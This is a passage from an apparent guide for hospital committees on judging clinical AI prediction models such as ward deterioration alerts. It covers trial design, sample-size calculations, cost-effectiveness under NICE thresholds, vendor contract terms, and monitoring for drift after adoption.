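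Other trials have had mixed results on whether such warnings save lives. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), a randomized trial with 39 doctors and 15,965 patients, software read heart tracings and warned doctors about patients at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the group with warnings died, a significant reduction. The review that covers CHARTwatch includes two controlled studies on sepsis. Shimabukuro and colleagues found lower mortality and shorter stays, while Scott and colleagues found no material effect. Hakimzada, a hospital doctor at Mount Sinai in New York, points out that the earlier single-hospital study of Epic's deterioration score found no reduction in deaths.

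*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) is also worth reading for a committee choosing a ward alert, because randomized trials of such software are still rare.

### Introducing an alert in steps

A hospital that intends to give every ward the alert can randomize the order in which wards get it. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, all wards start without the alert and switch over in groups. Staff often find this fairer than a trial in which half the wards never get the alert, and each ward can be compared with itself before and after the switch. But most patients with the alert arrive later than most patients without it, so anything else that changes over time can distort the result.

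SCREEN, a trial at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia, was unluckily timed. Its protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, describes a plan for 45 wards to switch to electronic sepsis alerts, five at a time and at two-month intervals, starting in late 2019, a few months before the pandemic.

The alert used a simple rule, not machine learning. It fired when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. On wards that hadn't switched yet, the software recorded the same alerts without showing them. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, published the results for 60,055 patients, and Critical Care Reviews sets them out in detail:

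| Outcome | With alerts | Without alerts | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 15% lower risk with alerts |
| Emergency call for cardiac arrest | 1.0% | 0.6% | 24% higher odds |
| Started dialysis or similar treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 20% higher odds |
| New *Clostridioides difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 30% higher odds |

Almost the same share of patients died in both groups, so the benefit appears only after adjustment. Some adjustment was necessary because 11.8% of patients with alerts had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of those without, and more patients with alerts had weakened immune systems. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the statistical model correctly accounted for the differences between the groups. If it did, screening prevented about one death for every 206 patients.

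Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* calls the benefit minuscule and cites an unadjusted difference of 0.1 percentage points, though that difference went against screening. Its argument that screening caused harm through overtreatment is more persuasive, and is consistent with the rise in *C. difficile*, an infection that antibiotics can bring on. Among patients who triggered an alert, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see it and 6.8% when they couldn't, so the alerts did change care. SCREEN provides some evidence that a ward alert can save lives, but the pandemic makes that evidence weaker than a trial of this size would normally provide.

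A trial planned in South Korea may provide better evidence. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), published in October, is the protocol for a stepped-wedge trial of software that predicts cardiac arrest. Its authors include staff of VUNO, a medical AI company, so it helps that they published their plan before the results.

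### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose 8% of the invented hospital's flagged patients die, or 100 of 1,250 a year, and the committee hopes that the alert will prevent a fifth of these deaths, bringing the rate down to 6.4%. The number of patients needed in each arm of an individually randomized trial is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

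where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two death rates. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which limits the chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that the trial would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. For 8% and 6.4%, the formula gives about 4,090 patients per arm. The hospital would need more than six years of alerts.

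The number depends heavily on what the trial measures:

| Change to detect | Patients per arm | Time at the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among flagged patients, 8% to 6.4% | 4,090 | 6.5 years |
| Deaths among flagged patients, 8% to 7.6% | 70,500 | 113 years |
| Deaths among all admissions, 1.44% to 1.24% | 52,000 | 10.4 years |
| Flagged patients reviewed within 30 minutes, 60% to 75% | 150 | 3 months |

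The first and third rows describe the same 20 lives saved each year, assuming that 0.5% of patients without an alert die. Counting everyone requires far more patients because most of them never had an alert that could help them. A trial that counts only flagged patients can be smaller, but it must run the model silently in the control group to identify the patients it would have flagged. Even then, the flagged groups may differ. In SCREEN, 14.6% of patients triggered an alert on wards where staff could see it and 17.6% on wards where they couldn't.

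The benefit in the second row would be well worth having. In the section on decision curves, staff learned something new from 105 of the 300 correct alerts. If one in 20 of those 105 alerts saved a life, about five fewer patients would die each year, but no single hospital of this size could ever detect the difference. A trial that finds no significant difference in deaths may have been too small.

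Clustering raises the numbers further, because patients on the same ward share staff and habits, so their outcomes tend to be alike. The trial has to multiply its sample size by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of patients per cluster and *ρ*, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. With 100 flagged patients per ward and a *ρ* of only 0.01, the multiplier is 1.99, and the trial needs about 8,140 patients per arm from 82 wards.

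Running the trial for longer only partly solves the problem. With a *ρ* of 0.01, a ward can never contribute as much information as 100 independent patients, however many it treats. Each arm therefore needs at least 41 wards, which rules out an ordinary cluster trial at a single hospital with, say, 20 wards. A stepped design can use fewer wards because it also compares each ward with itself, but such a hospital would still do better to join a trial with other hospitals.

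### The evidence behind cleared devices

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for registered prospective trials of the 1,357 distinct AI devices that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. They found them for only 34 devices, or 2.5%. Twelve had results on the public trial register, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. For just three devices, the trial's main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure.

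Company sponsors ran 32 of the 34 trials, and a quarter of the trials had fewer than 100 participants. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial.

The true numbers are probably somewhat higher. The researchers found registered trials through links in the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears a device, so they could easily have missed trials that began later. They couldn't open every summary, and they didn't systematically search for unregistered studies. But their table classes four of the 34 trials as retrospective, so the count of prospective trials may be slightly too high. They also didn't compare these devices with devices that don't use AI, many of which reach the market in the same way.

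*FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) points out that the review doesn't show the other 1,354 devices are unsafe or useless. For software that only measures an organ on a scan, accuracy may be a sensible main outcome. The review also leaves out the many prediction tools inside health records that the FDA has never examined. But even if the researchers missed nine out of every ten outcome trials, about 98% of the devices would still have none. A committee can safely assume that FDA clearance is little evidence of whether patients do better.

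Abulibdeh and colleagues propose collecting evidence in stages. Developers would first test a device on varied past data, then run a prospective study with at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and later run a trial at several centers with at least 2,000 patients, measuring outcomes that matter to patients. For many purposes, 2,000 patients is too few. With 1,000 patients per arm and a starting death rate of 8%, a trial could reliably detect a fall only if the rate dropped to about 4.9% or lower. Few alerts are likely to achieve that, because it would mean preventing almost 40% of deaths.

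### Reporting a trial, and deciding whether to run one

CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items to the general checklist for reporting randomized trials. Under these items, researchers should state which version of the software they tested, how they obtained its input data, and what happened when data were poor or missing. They should also describe the skills users needed, what the software showed them, and how its output contributed to decisions. They should analyze the software's errors, or explain why they didn't, and say whether others can access the software or its code.

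The model version and the handling of missing data are probably the most useful items for the hypothetical hospital, since a vendor may sell a newer version than the one tested in the trial. The supplement to *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, the published report of the CONCERN study, goes through this checklist and the ones for cluster-randomized and pragmatic trials.

There are far too many prediction models to give each one a large trial. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* recommends starting with a decision analysis, which combines the model's accuracy with the known effects of treatment to estimate how much patients could gain. If even the largest plausible gain is negligible, a trial would waste money. The next step is a smaller study of whether the model changes what clinicians do, because a model that doesn't change decisions is unlikely to change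 outcomes. The table above suggests that the invented hospital could finish such a study in about three months if it randomized individual patients.

A hospital can reasonably stop at showing that a model changes care if good trials have already shown that the resulting treatment works for the patients the model selects. For example, if a model prompts doctors to prescribe a proven drug to people who clearly qualify for it, the hospital mainly needs to know that more of them get it. Patients may still not benefit, as happened in the first nausea study, where doctors prescribed more of the drugs that had worked in trials.

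A full trial is also excessive when the model mainly saves clerical work, or when a wrong prediction leads only to a quick extra check. The case for a trial is much stronger if staff would use the model to withhold treatment, as in the radiotherapy example, because accuracy measured after launch can't show whether patients are being harmed.

The invented hospital's alert falls between these cases. Most false alerts do little harm, but some lead to needless treatment, and the hospital can't determine on its own whether the alert saves enough lives to justify that. If it has decided to introduce the alert anyway, it can randomize the order in which its wards receive it, agree beforehand on which outcomes to measure, and pool its results with those of other hospitals. This takes little more effort than an ordinary rollout, since the wards have to start in some order.

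## Working out whether the model is worth its cost

Money a hospital spends on an alert can't also pay for nurses or medicines, so even an alert that saves lives may be a poor purchase. Health economists compare the extra cost of a product with the extra health it brings and ask whether the same money would do more good elsewhere.

### The cost of a year in full health

The usual unit of health is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health. A year in poorer health counts as a fraction of a QALY. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) prefers to derive these fractions from EQ-5D, a short questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Researchers convert the answers into a single value using the public's judgments of how bad different states of health would be. A patient who lives seven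 more years at a value of 0.7 gains 4.9 QALYs.

The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, or ICER, is the extra cost of a product divided by the extra QALYs it brings, both compared with existing care. Suppose the invented hospital is in England and pays £100,000 a year for the model's licence. Each of the 1,250 alerts takes £60 of staff time, or £75,000 in all, so the total is £175,000 a year. If each death averted gains 5 QALYs, the results are:

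| Deaths averted a year | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY | Net monetary benefit at £20,000 per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | £1,750 | £1,825,000 |
| 5 | 25 | £7,000 | £325,000 |
| 2 | 10 | £17,500 | £25,000 |
| 1 | 5 | £35,000 | −£75,000 |

The last column puts costs and health in the same unit:

net monetary benefit = QALYs gained × value of a QALY − extra cost.

A positive result means the alert is worth its cost at the chosen value of a QALY. A negative cost-per-QALY ratio is harder to interpret, because −£5,000 per QALY could describe an alert that saves money and improves health or one that costs money and worsens health.

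At £20,000 per QALY, the alert has to avert 1.75 deaths a year to break even, or one for every 171 correct alerts. If it averted five deaths, as in the discussion of trial sizes, it would be very good value, although the hospital could not see the effect in its own death rates.

The trials are little help in choosing a row. If the CONCERN trial's reduction of one death per 250 patients held at the invented hospital, 40 fewer patients would die each year and a QALY would cost £875. If the alert helped patients no more than the predictions in the first nausea study did, the hospital would spend £175,000 for no benefit.

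### Costs that are easy to miss

Five QALYs per death averted may be too high an estimate, since many patients who deteriorate on a ward are old or already very ill. If each survivor gained only 2 QALYs, averting two deaths a year would cost £43,750 per QALY. Economists also discount future years, because people generally value a benefit more now than later. At 3% a year, five years in full health starting today count as about 4.7 QALYs.

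Survivors also need care. If rehabilitation, clinic visits and further hospital stays cost £30,000 per survivor, they would add £6,000 to the cost per QALY, however many deaths the alert averted. With two deaths averted, the cost per QALY would rise from £17,500 to £23,500.

The licence fee is also only part of what it takes to run the software. Plausible figures for the rest might be:

| Cost | Assumption | Cost per year |
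|---|---|---|
| Integration with the record system | £100,000 once, spread over five years | £20,000 |
| Local validation and silent running | £25,000 once, spread over five years | £5,000 |
| Monitoring and recalibration | Part of an analyst's time | £30,000 |
| Extra tests after false alerts | £100 each for one in five of the 950 | £19,000 |

These add £74,000 a year, which would bring the cost per QALY to £24,900 if two deaths are averted and survivors' later care is left out. Repeat alerts could matter more than everything in the table. At Duke's rate of 2.8 alerts per patient, staff time would cost £210,000 instead of £75,000, and this alone would raise the cost per QALY from £17,500 to £31,000. Repeat reviews are probably quicker than first ones, so the true increase should be smaller.

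The finance department will also want a budget impact analysis, because a product can be good value per QALY and still cost more than a hospital can afford in a given year. This analysis estimates how much the hospital's spending will change each year, without counting the health gained. If existing staff do the reviews, the invented hospital would pay £274,000 in the first year, when the one-off costs fall due, and £149,000 in each later year.

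### Why a model's value changes more than a drug's

A tablet contains the same dose in every hospital, and its effect on a given patient should be much the same next year. A prediction model's value depends on choices the hospital makes after buying it, starting with the alert threshold. Suppose that one in 150 correct alerts averts a death, and that staff review every flagged patient. The three thresholds from the decision curve then give these results:

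| Alert threshold | Alerts | Yearly cost | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY, against no model | Cost per extra QALY, against the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | £124,000 | 5.0 | £24,800 | |
| 10% | 1,250 | £175,000 | 10.0 | £17,500 | £10,200 |
| 5% | 2,800 | £268,000 | 13.3 | £20,100 | £27,900 |

The 20% threshold has the best ratio of correct to false alerts, but it spreads the fixed licence fee over too few of them. Lowering the threshold from 10% to 5% adds 1,550 alerts, at a cost of £27,900 for each QALY gained, so a hospital willing to pay £20,000 per QALY should stop at 10%. A vendor who compared the 5% threshold only with having no model would hide this, because that comparison makes it look almost acceptable.

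The model's value also depends on what staff do with the alerts. If they ignored half at random, the hospital would save £37,500 of staff time but prevent one death instead of two, and the cost per QALY would rise from £17,500 to £27,500.

Performance can also change over time. If sensitivity fell from 60% to 52.5% while the number of alerts stayed the same, a QALY would cost £20,000. In the test described in the section on faulty data, deleting 30% of lactate results lowered sensitivity to 54%, so losing that many in practice would use up most of the 7.5-point margin.

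If staff using the National Early Warning Score would have saved one of the two patients anyway, using the new model saves only one additional patient.

### What NICE asks for

NICE advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which products are worth paying for. Its manual for health technology covers devices, diagnostics and software, including predictive models. Under this manual, NICE generally considers a product cost-effective if it costs less than £20,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). The committee needs a stronger case above £20,000, and an even stronger one above £30,000. It considers how certain the estimate is, whether the calculation has missed any benefits, and the effect on health inequalities.

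A higher range of £25,000 to £35,000 now applies to technology appraisals, the programme best known for judging new medicines. Bean, Monteil and Hewitt date the change to March 2026 in *How Have NICE Committees Applied the New Cost Effectiveness Thresholds*. NICE says it is waiting for the government to decide whether the new range will cover its other guidance. Some software can already qualify for it, because Digital Health reported that NICE planned to open technology appraisals to digital products from April 2026. The choice of programme would matter for a model that averted one death a year at the invented hospital. Its cost of £35,000 per QALY would be at the very top of the range for technology appraisals but well above the range for other health technology.

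Few predictive models have been tested in a trial that measured deaths, so NICE accepts "linked evidence", in which the analyst joins results from different studies into a chain and justifies each link. For the invented hospital, the chain starts with 300 correct alerts a year. Of these, 105 give staff new information, and one in 20 of those 105 saves a life, averting about five deaths. Errors in the links multiply. If the share of alerts that give new information and the share of those that save a life were both half as large, the alert would avert 1.3 deaths a year, and a QALY would cost about £26,700 instead of £6,700.

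For software that changes after approval, the manual suggests calculating a "switching value", the value of one input at which the decision would reverse. The sensitivity of 52.5% is an example. NICE's guidance can then state the performance that later versions must maintain to remain cost-effective. Where adoption means new ways of working, the manual also suggests testing whether higher upfront costs would change the result.

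NICE can recommend a product for routine use, reject it, ask for more research, or allow the NHS to use it while the company collects more evidence, normally for up to three years. Most digital products have gone through the early process, which is designed for this last group. Harmala, Unwin and colleagues counted 236 digital technologies in 33 evaluations in *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies*, and 28 of those evaluations used the early process. Of the 27 evaluations NICE had published, 23 recommended at least some of the products for early or routine use. The most common essential gap, found in 15 evaluations, was evidence of effectiveness.

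A hospital should therefore check which kind of recommendation a vendor is quoting. NICE advises buyers who are negotiating the licence fee and contract length to bear in mind that an early recommendation may change.

Agencies in Canada, France, the Netherlands and Spain use similar methods, but with their own national values for EQ-5D answers, because people in different countries judge the same state of health differently. Public Finance's *NHS to shift from costs to outcomes under medtech procurement guidance* (2026) describes new national guidance in England that puts less pressure on buyers to choose the lowest price and gives more weight to patient outcomes and long-term value.

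### How much published evaluations assume

*The value for money of artificial intelligence-empowered precision medicine* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent review of such evaluations, covers 48 economic evaluations of AI tools that tailor care to individual patients. Of the 46 main results expressed as a cost per QALY, 41 (89%) showed that the tool saved money or was cost-effective.

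Of the review's 50 analyses (one study covered three tools), 84% relied on models of what would happen, and 16% used pragmatic trials or impact studies. Modelled analyses can include effects measured in trials. But only six of the 50 allowed for clinicians who don't follow the AI's advice, and only 16 gave a detailed breakdown of what the AI cost. Zhang and colleagues warn of "potential systematic optimism".

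The typical benefit was also small, with a median gain of 0.006 QALYs per person (about two days in full health) and a median saving of $26. Gains this small can still be worthwhile when a tool costs little per person, but a modest error in the assumed effect or cost could reverse the result. The choice of comparison also made a large difference. Estimates that compared AI with the best alternative had a net monetary benefit $665 lower than those that compared it with usual care or no intervention.

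Only four of the 46 results were clearly unfavourable. Three concerned diagnostic tools in Brazil, China and Malawi, perhaps because software saves less money where staff are paid less. The fourth concerned a risk prediction tool in the United States, and ward alerts belong to the same category. The highest cost in the review was $129,174 per QALY, and the worst estimate was a net loss of $2,022 per person. Unfavourable results may be underreported, since a company has little reason to publish an analysis that counts against its product.

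Other reviews report the same weakness. El Arab and Al Moosa (2025) covered 19 studies in *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence* and found that many left out infrastructure and indirect costs, so they may overstate the benefits. They also suggest that economic models that assume fixed performance overstate benefits by ignoring that AI systems learn. That reasoning is odd, because a system that improved with use would be worth more than such a model predicts. Assuming fixed performance is more likely to overstate the benefits of a system that gets worse. *Assessing the Value for Money of AI-Assisted Technologies for Older Adults* also found mostly favourable results, many based on modelling assumptions, expert opinion or limited real-world data.

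A reporting standard called CHEERS-AI should make such assumptions easier to find. It adds AI-specific items to CHEERS 2022, a general 28-item checklist for economic evaluations. Avsar, Elvidge and colleagues (2025) explain in *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards For Interventions That Use Artificial Intelligence* that earlier evaluations gave too little detail about the algorithms and how developers had built them. The team invited 119 experts to a three-stage survey on what to include. According to *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*, between 31 and 58 took part in each stage, and the team tried out the items on nine evaluations.

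Few published evaluations follow CHEERS-AI yet. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* reviewed 18 evaluations of AI eye screening. Seven used the general CHEERS checklist, and none used CHEERS-AI, which appeared after most of them. A committee can still use CHEERS-AI to ask a vendor for details that an evaluation leaves out.

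### A sepsis model with a 528% return

The favourable case closest to a ward alert comes from a 450-bed hospital in Palma, Spain. In *Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis*, Giglio, Macias-Fassio and colleagues (2026) studied BIAlert-Sepsis, a system they had helped to develop. Despite the title, the study is retrospective. It compares 6,168 patients with sepsis from before the system's launch in 2019 with 1,871 from afterwards, and leaves out the main pandemic years. The hospital already had rule-based sepsis alerts, so the new system was compared with a working alternative.

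After the launch, the share of these patients admitted to intensive care fell from 34.4% to 30.4%, and stays became slightly shorter. The average cost of an admission fell from €26,517 to €24,630. The researchers estimated a saving of about €1,801 per patient, projected it over five years, and subtracted €200,000 for installation and €100,000 a year for maintenance. This gave a projected net gain of €3.55 million, or a return on investment of 528%. Return on investment is the net gain divided by the cost, so the hospital would recover its costs and gain more than five times that amount.

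The main weakness is that costs were already falling by €129 per patient every quarter before the launch. If that trend had continued, the average cost would have dropped by roughly €3,700 between the middle of the first period and the middle of the second, about twice the observed drop. The pandemic may have interrupted the trend, but the simple before-and-after difference is no evidence that the software saved money.

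The researchers' other analyses are inconclusive. One that allowed for the earlier trend estimated an immediate drop of €1,550 per patient at launch, but its confidence interval just included zero. Costs fell much faster after the pandemic, when the hospital was also returning to normal. Another analysis estimated a reduction of 26%, but it also estimated that costs were otherwise rising by 4.7% a year, which is hard to reconcile with the decline before launch.

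Giglio and colleagues also ran 10,000 simulations, varying inputs such as bed costs and the number of patients with sepsis, and fewer than 3% showed a loss. But they assumed that the software had caused the savings, which is the main point in doubt.

The hospital would break even on the system even if only 16% of the projected benefits were real, because the discounted costs come to about €672,000 over five years and the projected benefits to €4.2 million. But the costs leave out the time staff spend on alerts and any tests after false ones. The study also did not measure deaths or QALYs, so it can't show how much patients' health improved for the money spent.

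### When the hospital's return differs from the patients' gain

Even a real reduction in hospital days may not leave the hospital with more money. Giglio and colleagues, the Spanish researchers, valued each day at the public payer's average rate, which includes staff and overheads. A hospital that discharges a patient a day early still pays for nurses and heating, and it will probably fill the bed with someone else. The researchers therefore call their figures an upper bound and describe the return as the value of freed capacity, not an immediate saving.

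The same problem affects claims about saved staff time. York Health Economics Consortium's *Does saving healthcare professionals’ time really save money?* gives the example of a tool that costs £25,000 a year and frees 1,500 hours of nursing time. At £50 an hour, the time is worth £75,000, so the tool seems to save £50,000. If nurses can put only a third of the hours to good use, it breaks even. Two spare minutes per nurse each day are unlikely to let anyone see another patient, whereas a free hour might. Likewise, the £75,000 of staff time in the invented hospital's example adds nothing to the wage bill if the response nurse is already on duty, but other patients get less of the nurse's time if the nurse was busy.

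Who benefits financially from shorter stays also depends on how the hospital is paid. A hospital paid a fixed sum per patient keeps the saving. If it is paid by the day, it loses income until another patient fills the bed, and the payer gets the saving.

Nobody pays the hospital for the deaths it averts. If the invented hospital's alert saved two lives a year but shortened no stays, the financial return would be −100%, even though each QALY gained would cost only £17,500. A model can also save money while harming patients. In the hypothetical radiotherapy example, the cancer center would have spent less on treatment, which would have counted as a saving in a return-on-investment analysis.

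## Deciding to adopt, and monitoring afterwards

A committee that has worked through all these checks will usually find that the results are mixed. For example, a model can be worth its licence fee but work poorly for patients whose records have gaps. Limits written down beforehand matter most at this point, because people who already want a product can easily excuse one bad result.

The limits have to allow for chance. Suppose the committee checks ten separate groups of patients, and a sound model has a 5% chance of failing in each. It will fail in at least one group about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10). If the model fails in a small group, it makes sense to collect more data before treating the failure as final.

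The committee should also ask for more evidence where an error could do more harm. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of software that identifies anatomy during gallbladder surgery, recommends stronger evidence the closer an output comes to an irreversible action. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests that an audit afterwards may be enough for administrative tasks. A risk score that sends a nurse to check on a patient therefore needs much less evidence than the same score used to start antibiotics automatically. The committee is approving a particular use of the model, and any new use needs a new decision.

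### Four possible verdicts

The committee can adopt the model fully, adopt it in stages, run it silently for longer, or reject it. Full adoption suits a model that has passed every check. If the committee knows the remaining problems and can contain them, for instance by limiting alerts to certain wards or patients, it can adopt the model in stages.

A longer silent run is worthwhile only if more data could change the decision, perhaps because few patients have deteriorated so far or the vendor has just repaired a data feed. Staff don't see the alerts during a silent run, so extending it can't show how they would respond to them.

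A hospital is right to reject a model that does no better than the method its wards already use, or whose vendor won't supply the information needed to judge it.

### The decision at the invented hospital

Suppose 30% of the invented hospital's patients have no lactate result when the model runs. The wards already use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which finds half of the patients who deteriorate and produces 950 false alerts, as many as the model. The committee requires the model to have a higher net benefit than NEWS and a sensitivity of at least 55% in any group with missing data.

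| | Patients who deteriorate | Found by NEWS | Found by the model | Found by the model, with NEWS if lactate is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate available | 350 | 175 | 210 | 210 |
| Lactate missing | 150 | 75 | 60 | 75 |
| Total | 500 | 250 | 270 | 285 |
| Net benefit | | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.018 |

The model passes on net benefit but fails the missing-data test because its sensitivity is only 40% in patients without a lactate result. With full adoption, clinicians would find 20 more deteriorating patients a year overall, but 15 fewer among those without a lactate result.

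The best option is to adopt the model in stages. The software would show the model's alerts only for patients with a lactate result and use NEWS for everyone else. This would find 35 more patients a year than the hospital finds now. NEWS also falls short of the 55% limit in patients without a lactate result, finding only 50% of those who deteriorate. The committee can accept this because these patients would be no worse off than they are today, but it should record the exception openly and leave the limit unchanged.

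Two scores on one ward may confuse staff, so the hospital should start the alerts on a few wards and then extend them to the rest in random order. Meanwhile, the model can keep scoring patients who have no lactate result, without showing staff the scores. The estimate of 40% sensitivity for these patients comes from deleting lactate results at random, and patients who were never tested may differ from those whose results were deleted. After three months, the silent run will include only about 37 untested patients who deteriorated, which leaves the sensitivity uncertain by about 16 percentage points either way. After eight months there will be about 100, and the committee can reconsider the question.

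### What to secure in the contract

The hospital will have the most bargaining power before it signs. It should ask for at least these terms:

| Term | What the vendor should provide |
|---|---|
| Training population | The hospitals, years and patients in the training data, and whom the developer left out |
| Validation results | Calibration and net benefit at hospitals that took no part in development, including for patients with missing inputs |
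| Notice of updates | Written warning of every change, and time to repeat the tests before it goes live |
| Data for monitoring | Every score, with its time, inputs and software version |
| Right to switch off | Freedom to stop using the model at any time, with no fee while it is off for safety reasons |

American hospitals will have more need of the first two terms after the federal disclosure rule ends in December 2026. Marcus Schabacker, head of ECRI, a nonprofit that evaluates medical technology, wants suppliers to provide something like a nutrition label, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). He also advises buyers to ask who else uses a device and whether those places are comparable to their own.

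A vendor's update can change a model that has already passed the hospital's tests. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals approve each update against criteria set in advance and keep the ability to return to the previous version. The monitoring data must include the scores of patients who had no alert so that analysts can investigate the patients the model missed.

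A Clinical Leader column about medical research (2026) also recommends a contractual right to audit AI tools or have outsiders evaluate them. In *Guidelines and quality criteria for artificial intelligence-based prediction models in healthcare*, the developer and the hospital monitor the model, while an independent third party periodically audits both the model and the monitoring.

A small hospital may not get all of this. The most valuable parts are probably the data and the right to switch the model off, because with them the hospital can find many problems and stop the harm without the vendor's cooperation.

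The right to switch the model off is of little use if nobody at the hospital knows who holds it. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) calls unclear responsibility for buying, monitoring and correcting clinical AI an "accountability vacuum". Health Data Management's report separates three decisions: overriding the software for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and declaring it safe to use again. At the invented hospital, any nurse could override an alert, the senior clinician on duty could suspend the model, and only the committee could restart it. The senior clinician could therefore stop a faulty model at night without waiting for the committee to meet.

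### How an unchanged model drifts

A model's performance can change even if nobody alters the model. This is called drift. The patients may become older or sicker, doctors may adopt a new treatment, or the laboratory may replace a machine. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, reviewed 18 studies and found performance changes linked to all these kinds of cause and to a hospital's own software. In one study, false positives varied with the make of scanner.

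Drift often affects a model's calibration before its ranking of patients. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* followed a model that predicted whether COVID-19 patients in New York would survive for 28 days. In an early test, 22% of patients died. Among 25,677 later patients, only 11% died, because the virus, vaccination rates and treatments had changed. The AUROC fell only from 0.772 to 0.758, but the average gap between predicted and observed risk rose from 4.7 to 11.9 percentage points.

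The researchers then tested automatic updating. After every 500 patients, the software checked calibration in the latest 2,000 and corrected the model if the average gap was above 3 points. This reduced the overall gap to 1.6 points. Only moving all the predicted risks up or down together reduced it to 2.1, so most of the error came from overpredicting deaths. At the invented hospital, 2,000 patients would be about ten weeks of admissions, and roughly 100 of them would deteriorate.

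### What to watch after adoption

The hospital needs several measures because some faults show up within hours and others take months:

| Measure | Value expected at the invented hospital | How often to check |
|---|---|---|
| Input completeness | Lactate available for 70% of patients | Daily |
| Number of alerts | About 24 flagged patients a week | Weekly |
| Overrides | Around three in four alerts | Monthly |
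| Calibration | About 125 deteriorations a quarter if the alerts prevent none | Quarterly |
| Outcomes by subgroup | Depends on the group | Yearly |

If patients arrive independently, the weekly number of flagged patients will usually vary between 14 and 34 by chance alone. A week with 50 would justify a call to technical staff. Calibration takes longer to check. If 125 deteriorations are expected in a quarter, the actual number could easily be 22 higher or lower by chance, so a quarterly check would often miss a calibration error of less than about 18%.

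A sharp change in overrides needs a closer look, whether the rate rises or falls.

The software might also become less accurate on only one ward or with only one type of machine. The hospital should record near misses that staff report, since a nurse may notice a strange score long before the problem affects a yearly average.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* adds organisational checks, including whether staff are trained, follow the instructions and use the software only for the purposes it was designed for.

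### When a successful model looks worse

Successful alerts can look like drift. In the earlier example, where the response team prevented 100 of the 300 deteriorations, the flagged patients had an average predicted risk of 24%, but only 16% deteriorated. On a calibration plot, the model would appear to overestimate risk.

An analyst might try to correct the model by reducing every predicted risk by a third. Patients whose original risk was between 10% and 15% would then fall below the threshold and no longer trigger an alert. Without the help that an alert brings, some would deteriorate as they did before the hospital had the model.

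Recalibration was the right response in New York because vaccines and better treatments would have reduced deaths whether or not anyone used the model. At the invented hospital, the risk fell only because staff responded to the alerts. A calibration plot can't distinguish the two cases. El Arab and colleagues describe a study by Kim and colleagues in which monitoring that accounted for this feedback could avoid harmful retraining.

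*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (2022) suggests one remedy, which is to look only at patients who received standard care. If a high score leads doctors to give antibiotics, the analyst leaves out the patients who got them, because nobody can know what would have happened to those patients otherwise. But doctors choose whom to treat, so an untreated patient with a high score may be someone the doctor could see was well.

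Weighting can partly correct for this. If only one in four patients with similar records goes untreated, the analyst counts that patient four times, to represent the three who were treated as well. This works only if the records contain the doctors' main reasons for treating and some patients of each kind go untreated. It cannot work for patients with very high scores if staff treat all of them.

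The analyst can combine such weights with a cumulative sum, a running total of the differences between observed and expected events. Small differences in the same direction add up, so the total can reveal a lasting change that is too small to detect in any single month.

A simpler check is to track how many patients below the alert threshold deteriorate, since they had no alert that could have changed their care. In the hospital's original table, 200 of these 8,750 patients deteriorated, or 2.3%. If the rate later rises to 4% and the mix of predicted risks is the same, something other than successful alerts is probably responsible. But this check is little help in judging whether the model is still accurate for high-risk patients.

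### Withholding some alerts at random

*Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes the choice between data from ordinary care and data from an intervention as one of the main decisions in monitoring. Data from ordinary care are the most convenient. An intervention could involve withholding a small share of alerts at random, so that the two groups of patients differ systematically only in whether staff saw the alert.

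Suppose the invented hospital withheld 10% of its alerts, which would affect 125 patients a year. About 30 of them (24%) would deteriorate, compared with 16% of the patients whose alerts were sent. The committee could conclude that the model was still well calibrated and that the alerts were preventing harm. However, a year's data would only just be enough, because the difference of 8 percentage points would be barely statistically significant.

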